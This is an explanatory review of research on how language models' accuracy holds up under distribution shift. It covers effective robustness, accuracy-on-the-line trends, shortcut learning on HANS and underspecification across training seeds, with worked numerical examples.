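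These calculations assume that a model does equally well on a given type of question wherever the text comes from. Their failure suggests that models did worse on Reddit and Amazon text even when the questions were, by these crude measures, of the same type.

### Effective robustness

The slope for Amazon is well above 1, so models with higher SQuAD scores had smaller drops. AllenNLP BiDAF lost 21.0 points on Amazon, while BERT-Large, which does much better on SQuAD, lost 11.9. A new method that shows a smaller drop may therefore do nothing specific for robustness, because any improvement on SQuAD would probably have had the same effect.

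Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two. Let acc₁(f) be the in-domain accuracy of model *f* and acc₂(f) its out-of-domain accuracy. Researchers fit a trend β to ordinary models, which predicts out-of-domain accuracy from in-domain accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the predicted value:

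ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Five of the models that Miller and colleagues tested are enough for an illustration:

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF+SelfAttention+ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 |

The straight line that fits these points best, by least squares, is

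predicted Amazon score = 1.636 × SQuAD score − 70.8

XLNet and its variant XLNet-123 have nearly the same SQuAD score, but on Amazon XLNet is below the trend line and XLNet-123 appears to be above it. XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD, so the line predicts 84.8 on Amazon. It scored 81.7, which gives an effective robustness of −3.1 points. XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on SQuAD, so the line predicts 84.5 on Amazon. It scored 85.7, which gives an effective robustness of +1.2 points.

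Positive effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, because a method can lower both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the model's out-of-domain accuracy minus that of the same model without the method. On a test with neighbouring video frames, image classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were less accurate than ordinary models both in and out of domain.

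Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that most methods meant to improve robustness did not raise accuracy on new natural, unedited photographs above the level predicted from accuracy on the original test set. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that did not always help. One model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the predicted level.

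### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. For many pairs of datasets, in-domain accuracy predicted out-of-domain accuracy almost perfectly. Between CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and a later replication of it, a straight line fitted to the results accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.997). Changing the architecture, the amount of training data from the same source or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it.

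In these experiments, out-of-domain accuracy was often much lower than in-domain accuracy but still highly predictable from it. The general bounds of Ben-David and colleagues, which they tried out on product reviews, do not predict this close relationship. They limit how far apart a model's in-domain and out-of-domain errors can be, so they allow models with the same in-domain accuracy to have very different accuracies elsewhere.

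The relation is close to linear only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages fails if the models vary widely. The line fitted to the five reading models predicts a negative Amazon score for any model with less than about 43 on SQuAD. Researchers therefore stretch both ends of each axis with either the logit or the probit. The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(p/(1 − p)). The probit, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point with a share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On the Amazon reading test, the probit raises R² from 0.89 to 0.94.

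The choice of scale can change the verdict on a model. Refitting the five reading models on a logit scale gives

logit(Amazon) = 0.906 × logit(SQuAD) − 0.845

After conversion back to F1 scores, this predicts 86.3 for XLNet and 85.8 for XLNet-123, so effective robustness is −4.6 for XLNet and −0.1 for XLNet-123. The apparent advantage of XLNet-123 came from using a straight line for a curved relation.

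Miller and colleagues (2021) offer a simple mathematical model of how such lines could arise. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions. The domain shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that its developer chose without knowing that direction,

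Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the push has almost no effect on which side of the classifier's boundary a point falls. The change in distance and width still matters, but it affects every classifier in the same way. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5% and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%. The better classifier drops less, even though it has no special robustness. Real text and images are far more complicated, but the example shows that models don't have to be similar for their accuracies to fall on a precise line.

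### Where the relation fails

The same mathematical model also suggests when to expect exceptions. The relation depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifier, so it can break if an adversary picks the shift after seeing the classifier, or if the pretraining data contain information about the new domain. It can also break if the clouds change shape rather than size.

Miller and colleagues (2021) tested the point about shape by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

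They found the most worrying exception in the medical task of deciding whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. On samples from a new hospital, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For a task like this, the in-domain score is little help in choosing a model for a new hospital. The trend was also irregular for one version of a wildlife-photo dataset.

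Miller and colleagues (2020) also ran their models on an older adversarial test, in which a program adds a misleading sentence to each passage and keeps the version on which the model does worst. The fit was weaker on this test, with an R² of 0.82 on the probit scale, compared with 0.94 or more for the four new test sets.

The correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, meaning features irrelevant to the correct answer, can be enough to cause this. This could happen because a model that memorises wrong labels has to use irrelevant details to do so, and those details may do little harm in-domain but a lot elsewhere.

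### Which question-answering methods rise above the line

Most models in the 2020 experiment were fine-tuned on SQuAD alone, but some came from a separate competition whose entrants trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the trend. Many of the others were on or near the trend, so more training data did not reliably improve robustness.

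*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is a much broader comparison, covering over 350 models of up to 175 billion parameters. It uses SQuAD as the in-domain test and 15 other datasets, including the four new ones, as out-of-domain tests.

Most of what they varied made no clear difference. Models with different architectures followed the same trend after ordinary fine-tuning, which adds a component that marks the start and end of the answer and adjusts every parameter. Model size was not strongly related to effective robustness in the two families they checked. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters had no clear effect, and neither did two training methods designed to improve robustness.

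What mattered was how a model had learned the task. Awadalla and colleagues found three groups above the line:

- zero-shot models, which receive only the passage and the question, with no training on SQuAD;
- models that use in-context learning, which means that they see a few solved examples in their input but their parameters do not change;
- models fine-tuned on a small number of examples to write out the answer as text, without the added component.

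Fine-tuning on a small number of examples was not enough by itself to produce effective robustness, since models with the added component stayed near the ordinary trend. For GPT-type models in the third group, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while SQuAD scores improved. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model specialise in its training dataset at the expense of more general abilities.

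Higher effective robustness did not mean higher scores. The best model on SQuAD, which was fully fine-tuned, had about the same average out-of-domain score as the best in-context learner and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. A user who expected some Wikipedia questions would therefore have chosen the fine-tuned model, despite its lower effective robustness.

The averages also hide differences between datasets. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with text from web searches, only two of the zero-shot and in-context models had an advantage, both of them large. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after passing about 70 on SQuAD, so no single line fits their results. These datasets also differ from SQuAD in their questions and annotators, not just their text. Miller and colleagues (2020) note that human scores differ by 10 points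 between SQuAD and NewsQA, one of the datasets in the comparison. Part of a drop in a model's score may therefore come from different annotation rules.

### When models have different training data

Plotting zero-shot and fine-tuned models on the same chart can be misleading. SQuAD, on the horizontal axis, is in-domain only for the models fine-tuned on it, which gives them an advantage there. If a zero-shot model has a lower SQuAD score for this reason alone, the trend predicts a low score on other test sets, and the model seems robust when it exceeds that prediction.

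*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter for image models. It compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the rebuilt ImageNet test set as the out-of-domain test. When in-domain accuracy was measured on ImageNet, the YFCC models had higher effective robustness. When it was measured on a YFCC test set, the ImageNet models mostly did. In both cases, the models that looked more robust were the ones that had not been trained on the dataset used for the in-domain test.

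Their remedy is to use one in-domain test set for each source of training data and to predict out-of-domain accuracy from both scores at once. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two in-domain tests, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b )

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and researchers fit w₁, w₂ and b to a large set of models. The trend is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. The fit includes some models trained on mixtures of the two sources, so that the plane is not biased towards either.

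Shi and colleagues tried this on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. One of their out-of-domain tests was the CIFAR-10 replication for which *Accuracy on the Line* reports an R² of 0.997. The ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on that test when they controlled only for CIFAR-10 accuracy, and 0.6 points when they also controlled for ImageNet accuracy. They report that the robustness of CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned images, is also smaller under the new measure.

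Shi and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, so their result doesn't show that the advantage of zero-shot question answering is an illusion. An experiment in *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that such an advantage can be partly real. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its replication than models trained on it, but they still lost some. Neither test set was in-domain for them, so they probably lost accuracy because the replication is harder. The rest of the drop in models trained on CIFAR-10 would then come from specialising in that dataset.

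The remedy is harder to apply to language models. It requires a test set that matches each model's training data, and it is unclear what that test set would contain for a model pretrained on much of the public web. Shi and colleagues also compare only two training sources at a time, because each extra source means training more models to fit the trend.

### Language models trained on the web

Later work on language models gives reason for caution in using the trend either to judge robustness or to estimate accuracy. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) measured how far two families of language models were above or below the trend on several datasets during fine-tuning. They found that doing better than predicted on one dataset did not consistently indicate doing so on another. A single effective-robustness figure, such as XLNet's on Amazon reviews,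 should therefore be read as a result about that dataset.

Contamination affects the other use. The conclusion that SQuAD had survived years of reuse depended on a secret test set and on models that had mostly not been trained on its questions. The training data of models trained on the web may include both the questions and the answers of a public test. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can then learn from a model's answers to the test questions alone. He proves that an accurate estimate is possible only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up most of what the model will face. A transit company's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, because so many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass. If the model has memorised the answer, it will still be right when the next passenger asks. In reading comprehension, however, users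 can always bring a new passage, and memorising old ones does not help with it.

Talwar accepts that models' scores on old tests still correlate with their scores on new ones, as with the school-arithmetic tests that researchers rebuilt to detect contamination. An old test can therefore still be useful for ranking models even when it overstates their accuracy on new questions.

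## Sentence inference: equal test scores, unequal results elsewhere

The reading-comprehension models had widely differing SQuAD scores, and models with higher scores usually did better on other text too. This doesn't show how models with the same in-domain score compare on other text. Some of the clearest evidence on that comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

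Each NLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". Given a premise that the speaker lives in Carrollton, the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, because the speaker may or may not own a house there.

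### SNLI and MNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a Stanford corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw captions without the photos and wrote three more for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

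Using photos also helped define contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same event, and annotators can assume this when both describe one photo. Four more workers labelled each pair in a sample of about 10% of the corpus. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

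Captions are short and concrete, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI to address this. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. Only five genres appear in the training set. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

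The change of genre mattered very little. After training on MNLI, ESIM, one of the best neural networks for the task at the time, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, which contains five unfamiliar genres. It scored only 60.7% on SNLI, 11.6 points below its matched score, although SNLI has the same three labels and was collected in a similar way. The same network scored 86.7% on SNLI when it was trained on SNLI.

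### Clues in the hypothesis

When people write sentences to fit an assigned label, their wording can reveal that label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) cites an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she is "not" taking money for them, and a neutral sentence by adding that she sells them to provide for her family. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses performed well on NLI datasets, even though the task is to compare each hypothesis with its premise.

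These clues are still a problem for researchers who use the data. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses it to test large language models. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest clues to a contradiction in SNLI were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Product-of-experts training gives less weight to training pairs that a hypothesis-only model can already label. It raised SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points, but SNLI's test set contains the same clues, so this gain is little evidence of better accuracy on other data.

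The problem persists when language models write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers were also highly accurate on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's pairs did much better on other language models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the models word their sentences in similar ways.

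Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works for most of the training distribution but is not the rule the task is meant to teach. An example is "answer contradiction if the hypothesis contains *not*". An in-domain test set cannot reliably reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut usually works there too.

### Three shortcuts based on word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI also rely on overlap between the two sentences. They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three possible shortcuts:

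| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence that uses only its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

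The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is a special case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. The other two are right about 95% of the time.

A model may not learn much even from the counterexamples. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

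McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. They chose nouns that could plausibly perform or undergo the actions, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis as absurd. For constructions that depend on particular verbs, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in those constructions. They merged contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" because the line between the two was often unclear for these sentences. HANS therefore has two possible answers, and random guessing would get 50% right.

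BERT, the pretrained model from 2018, scored 84% on MNLI. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer:

| Shortcut | Hypothesis follows, % correct | Hypothesis does not follow, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

The six groups are equally large, so BERT's overall accuracy is about 55%. BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything, which this figure alone doesn't distinguish from mostly guessing. Three older networks did the same, and none scored above 11% in any non-entailment group.

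BERT's accuracy also varied within each group. It got none of the simplest cases right, where the subject and object swap places ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly classified "The doctor resigned" as not implied about half the time, but almost never did so for "The lawyer danced".

HANS is somewhat harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in earlier work, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it did not (77%), so these shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes.

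### Missing examples or a missing ability?

BERT might have failed because it could not represent the difference between subject and object, or because training on MNLI rarely required it to use that difference. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data. BERT then scored about 100% in all six groups, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The training data were therefore a large part of the problem.

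It is less clear whether the extra pairs taught BERT a general rule, since it could have learned the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on some of them and badly on others. For example, it scored 0% on passive sentences with a true entailment, probably because the only passive examples left in the added data were non-entailments. They also tested it on an outside dataset of comparisons, with sentences like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". The extra pairs raised accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Adding examples can replace one shortcut with another, and the HANS score alone would not reveal this.

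### One hundred runs of the same training

Fine-tuning BERT involves chance because a new component on top of the pretrained network starts with random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines both. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only those initial weights and the order of the examples.

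| Test | Lowest, % | Mean, % | Highest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS non-entailment: lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS non-entailment: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS non-entailment: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The 100 models were nearly interchangeable on MNLI. On average, two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526, some of which arguably have incorrect labels. The models' scores spanned 1.2 points, which is less than the width of the 95% confidence interval for a single score (about ±0.7 points).

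On the lexical overlap cases, the same models' accuracy differed by 50 points. When subject and object were swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Sampling error in the questions cannot explain this, since the confidence interval for a score of 28% on 5,000 examples is about plus or minus 1.2 points. However, the examples come from five templates, so the results are much weaker evidence about other constructions.

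This variation makes single-run comparisons unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains BERT once and gets 16% on the lexical overlap cases, as in the original HANS experiment, then trains it once with a new method and gets 40%. Both figures are within about one standard deviation (12 points) of the mean for ordinary BERT, so the new method may have had no effect.

Random seeds can also matter in-domain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) covers 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true generalisation error was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent differences between runs were due to chance on the particular test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24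 and 2.08 points, so some runs really were better than others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the HANS results vary because fine-tuning can end in many different places. Training changes a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss, and there may be many separate valleys where the loss is about equally low. The starting weights and the order of examples then determine which valley a run ends in. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support for this idea from Juneja and colleagues, who found in 2022 that the runs that did relatively well on the lexical overlap cases and the runs that failed badly lay in separate valleys.

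### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem is common throughout machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on the training distribution. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified, because it has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

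If two models *f* and *g* from the same procedure have nearly equal generalisation errors on the training distribution *P* (R_P(f) ≈ R_P(g)), their errors on another distribution *Q*, R_Q(f) and R_Q(g), may still be far apart. A test set drawn from *P* cannot show which model is better on *Q*.

Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.07%) contradict the lexical overlap shortcut. If such pairs are equally rare in the in-domain test set, getting all of them wrong lowers a model's accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points.

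D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the features that work best in training are wrong for the intended use. Their example of a structural conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would do worse on the training images, so every model trained on them should have the same defect. Under underspecification, some of the models with equal test scores may not have the defect, but the training procedure has no way to select them.

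The variation on HANS is good evidence of underspecification, but it does not explain every failure. On passive sentences where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, all 100 BERT models scored between 0% and 4%. Trying more seeds would probably not have helped there. This consistent failure could come from a structural conflict or from a tendency that all the runs share.

D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining, using five copies of BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, that differed only in their pretraining seed. They fine-tuned each copy on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on the matched MNLI test set stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. They then ran the 100 models on HANS and on a suite of other stress tests, which make changes such as adding spelling errors or meaningless phrases like "and true is true". Results varied much more on most of these tests than on MNLI, and both the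 pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected them.

MNLI accuracy was a poor predictor of which models did best on HANS. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Among the stress tests, MNLI accuracy correlated most strongly with the one for spelling errors, at 0.43. Most of the stress tests also correlated only weakly with each other, except for pairs that tested the same thing. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that claims about an architecture or a training method require testing models trained with several seeds.

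### Do results on one dataset carry over to another?

Researchers often test for generalisation with one out-of-domain dataset and treat a good score as a sign that the model has learned the task. The weak correlations between stress tests also cast doubt on this practice. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether it is justified for newer and much larger models than BERT.

The models came from two openly available families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). Each model was fine-tuned on either MNLI or SNLI, using only 32, 64 or 128 examples. It received the premise and hypothesis as a yes-or-no question, where "yes" meant entailment. Neutral examples were removed because datasets define that label differently. This left two labels, so chance accuracy is 50%.

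The out-of-domain tests were MNLI or SNLI, whichever the model had not trained on, and six other datasets. SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general entailment test. HANS, PAWS and ANLI are adversarial, and people wrote ANLI to fool existing models.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as one about flights from New York to Florida and another about flights from Florida to New York. The best models of the time scored below 40% on PAWS when trained on existing paraphrase data. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised this to 85%, much as the extra HANS examples had raised BERT's score.

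The largest model in each family had these accuracies, in per cent, after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS. It appears to be the better model out of domain when tested only on MNLI or SciTail, but OLMo2 32B appears better on HANS, ANLI, WNLI or PAWS.

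### Taking out the effect of in-domain accuracy

Scores on two out-of-domain datasets usually rise together during fine-tuning, simply because the model is getting better at the task. To find out whether the datasets have anything more in common, Boglioni and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, in four steps:

1. During fine-tuning, they measured in-domain accuracy and accuracy on every out-of-domain dataset at a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model).
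2. For each out-of-domain dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy from in-domain accuracy.
3. They subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint. The difference is called the residual.
4. They calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of datasets.

The residual is similar to effective robustness, except that the trend comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many models. A positive partial correlation means that checkpoints that do better than expected on one dataset also tend to do so on the other.

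In an invented example with five checkpoints and two out-of-domain datasets, A and B, the best-fitting straight lines are 0.8 × in-domain accuracy + 4 for A and 0.6 × in-domain accuracy + 16 for B.

| Checkpoint | In-domain, % | A: actual | A: predicted | A: residual | B: actual | B: predicted | B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 52 | +2 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 2 | 65 | 55 | 56 | −1 | 58 | 55 | +3 |
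| 3 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| 4 | 75 | 63 | 64 | −1 | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 68 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

The actual accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.75, which makes the two datasets look like tests of the same ability. For the residuals, multiply the two values in each row and add up the products, which gives −6 − 3 − 4 + 1 − 2 = −14. The squared residuals add up to 14 for A and 24 for B. The partial correlation is therefore

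r = −14 / √(14 × 24) ≈ −0.76

When in-domain accuracy was controlled for, checkpoints that did unusually well on A tended to do unusually badly on B. The original correlation came entirely from general improvement during training.

### The sign depends on the model

In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found that two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a strong negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI rather than SNLI made no clear difference to their strength. The relation between two test sets therefore seems to depend on the model and its training data, so a researcher cannot establish that HANS, for example, is a good stand-in for PAWS in every case.

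The choice of checkpoint also mattered, at least for OPT, whose out-of-domain accuracy rose and fell unpredictably during fine-tuning. OLMo2's accuracy was much steadier.

Some of the changes in sign may be noise. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate models. When a model's accuracy stays close to 50%, as OPT's did on PAWS, its residuals probably reflect chance more than ability. The differences in accuracy between datasets are firmer evidence because they do not depend on the regression.

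Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They studied only NLI, because other tasks lack enough dedicated out-of-domain test sets. They did not have the computing resources for models larger than about 30 billion parameters. They also could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Their contamination checks were mostly inconclusive, but suggest that the models had not simply memorised the tests. The training sets were also very small, and a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples might behave differently.

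Even with these limits, the results show that a good score on one out-of-domain dataset does not establish that a model is robust in general. The score is evidence about that dataset and perhaps similar ones. A claim of general robustness needs several training runs and several datasets that differ in different ways, with separate results for each dataset. For example, OPT 30B averages 64% across the seven out-of-domain sets above, but the average does not show that it succeeds on MNLI and fails on PAWS.

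### What in-domain accuracy still predicts

One objection is that partial correlation removes the most useful predictor, in-domain accuracy, by design. The image and reading-comprehension experiments showed that models with higher in-domain accuracy usually have higher out-of-domain accuracy too. Boglioni and colleagues accept this, and they control for in-domain accuracy because of it.

Their own figures give the reply considerable support. Across the seven models fine-tuned on 128 MNLI examples, in-domain accuracy correlates at 0.83 with average accuracy on the seven out-of-domain datasets. The correlation is still 0.72 without the weakest model, OLMo2 13B. A buyer who knew only the MNLI scores could make a reasonable guess about which models would do better on average out of domain.

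The guess would be much less reliable for a particular dataset. In-domain accuracy correlates at 0.97 with accuracy on SNLI and 0.75 with accuracy on HANS, but at −0.15 with accuracy on PAWS. OLMo2 7B scored 59.1% on PAWS and all four OPT models scored below 50%, although three of them had higher MNLI accuracy than OLMo2 7B by more than 9 points and the fourth by 6.5.

The correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS in the BERT-Large experiment is compatible with the 0.75 here. The BERT-Large models were all within one point of each other on MNLI, whereas these seven range from 61.2% to 89.0%. In-domain accuracy helps in choosing between a model at 61% and one at 89%, but it is almost no help in choosing between models at 83.9% and 84.3%.

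## Pretraining and later training: what improves accuracy on other datasets

BERT failed on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, despite being pretrained on about 3 billion tokens. But it lost much less accuracy than earlier networks did on ordinary text from other sources. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured the difference with 13 models and seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*.

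Some of the datasets record where each text came from, so the researchers could train on one part and test on another. They split restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product, MNLI's sentence pairs by genre, and a set of reading questions by news outlet (CNN or the *Daily Mail*). They split STS-B, a dataset for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, into two kinds of news text and two kinds of caption. They also paired SST-2, which has short, pithy film reviews by experts, with IMDb, which has long ones by ordinary viewers.

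Most of the older models used word2vec or GloVe, which give each word a fixed list of numbers learned from a large text collection. The rest of the network started from random weights and learned only from the task data. In BERT and its relative RoBERTa, pretraining had already set the weights of nearly the whole network. These are some of the accuracies on film reviews, in per cent (an LSTM reads words in order, and a ConvNet looks at short runs of words):

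| Model | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 82.1 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| BERT Large | 92.9 | 88.6 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 |

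After training on IMDb, BERT Base and the LSTM with GloVe were half a point apart in-domain but 7.7 points apart on SST-2. Higher in-domain accuracy therefore can't explain all of BERT's advantage. The result is less clear for training on SST-2 and testing on IMDb, because the ConvNet's accuracy dropped about as little as BERT's, though its in-domain accuracy was lower.

### Harder questions or an unfamiliar source?

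Accuracy can drop partly because the new questions are harder. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on both halves of each pair, so their tables can be used for the same check as in the film-genre experiment, which compares two copies of a model on the same test set when only one copy was trained on data from that set's source.

On news questions, an older reading model trained on CNN scored 39.0% on CNN and 29.7% on the *Daily Mail*, a drop of 9.3 points. The same model trained on the *Daily Mail* scored only 30.8% there. Training on CNN instead of the *Daily Mail* therefore accounts for about 1 point of the drop, and the rest came from harder questions.

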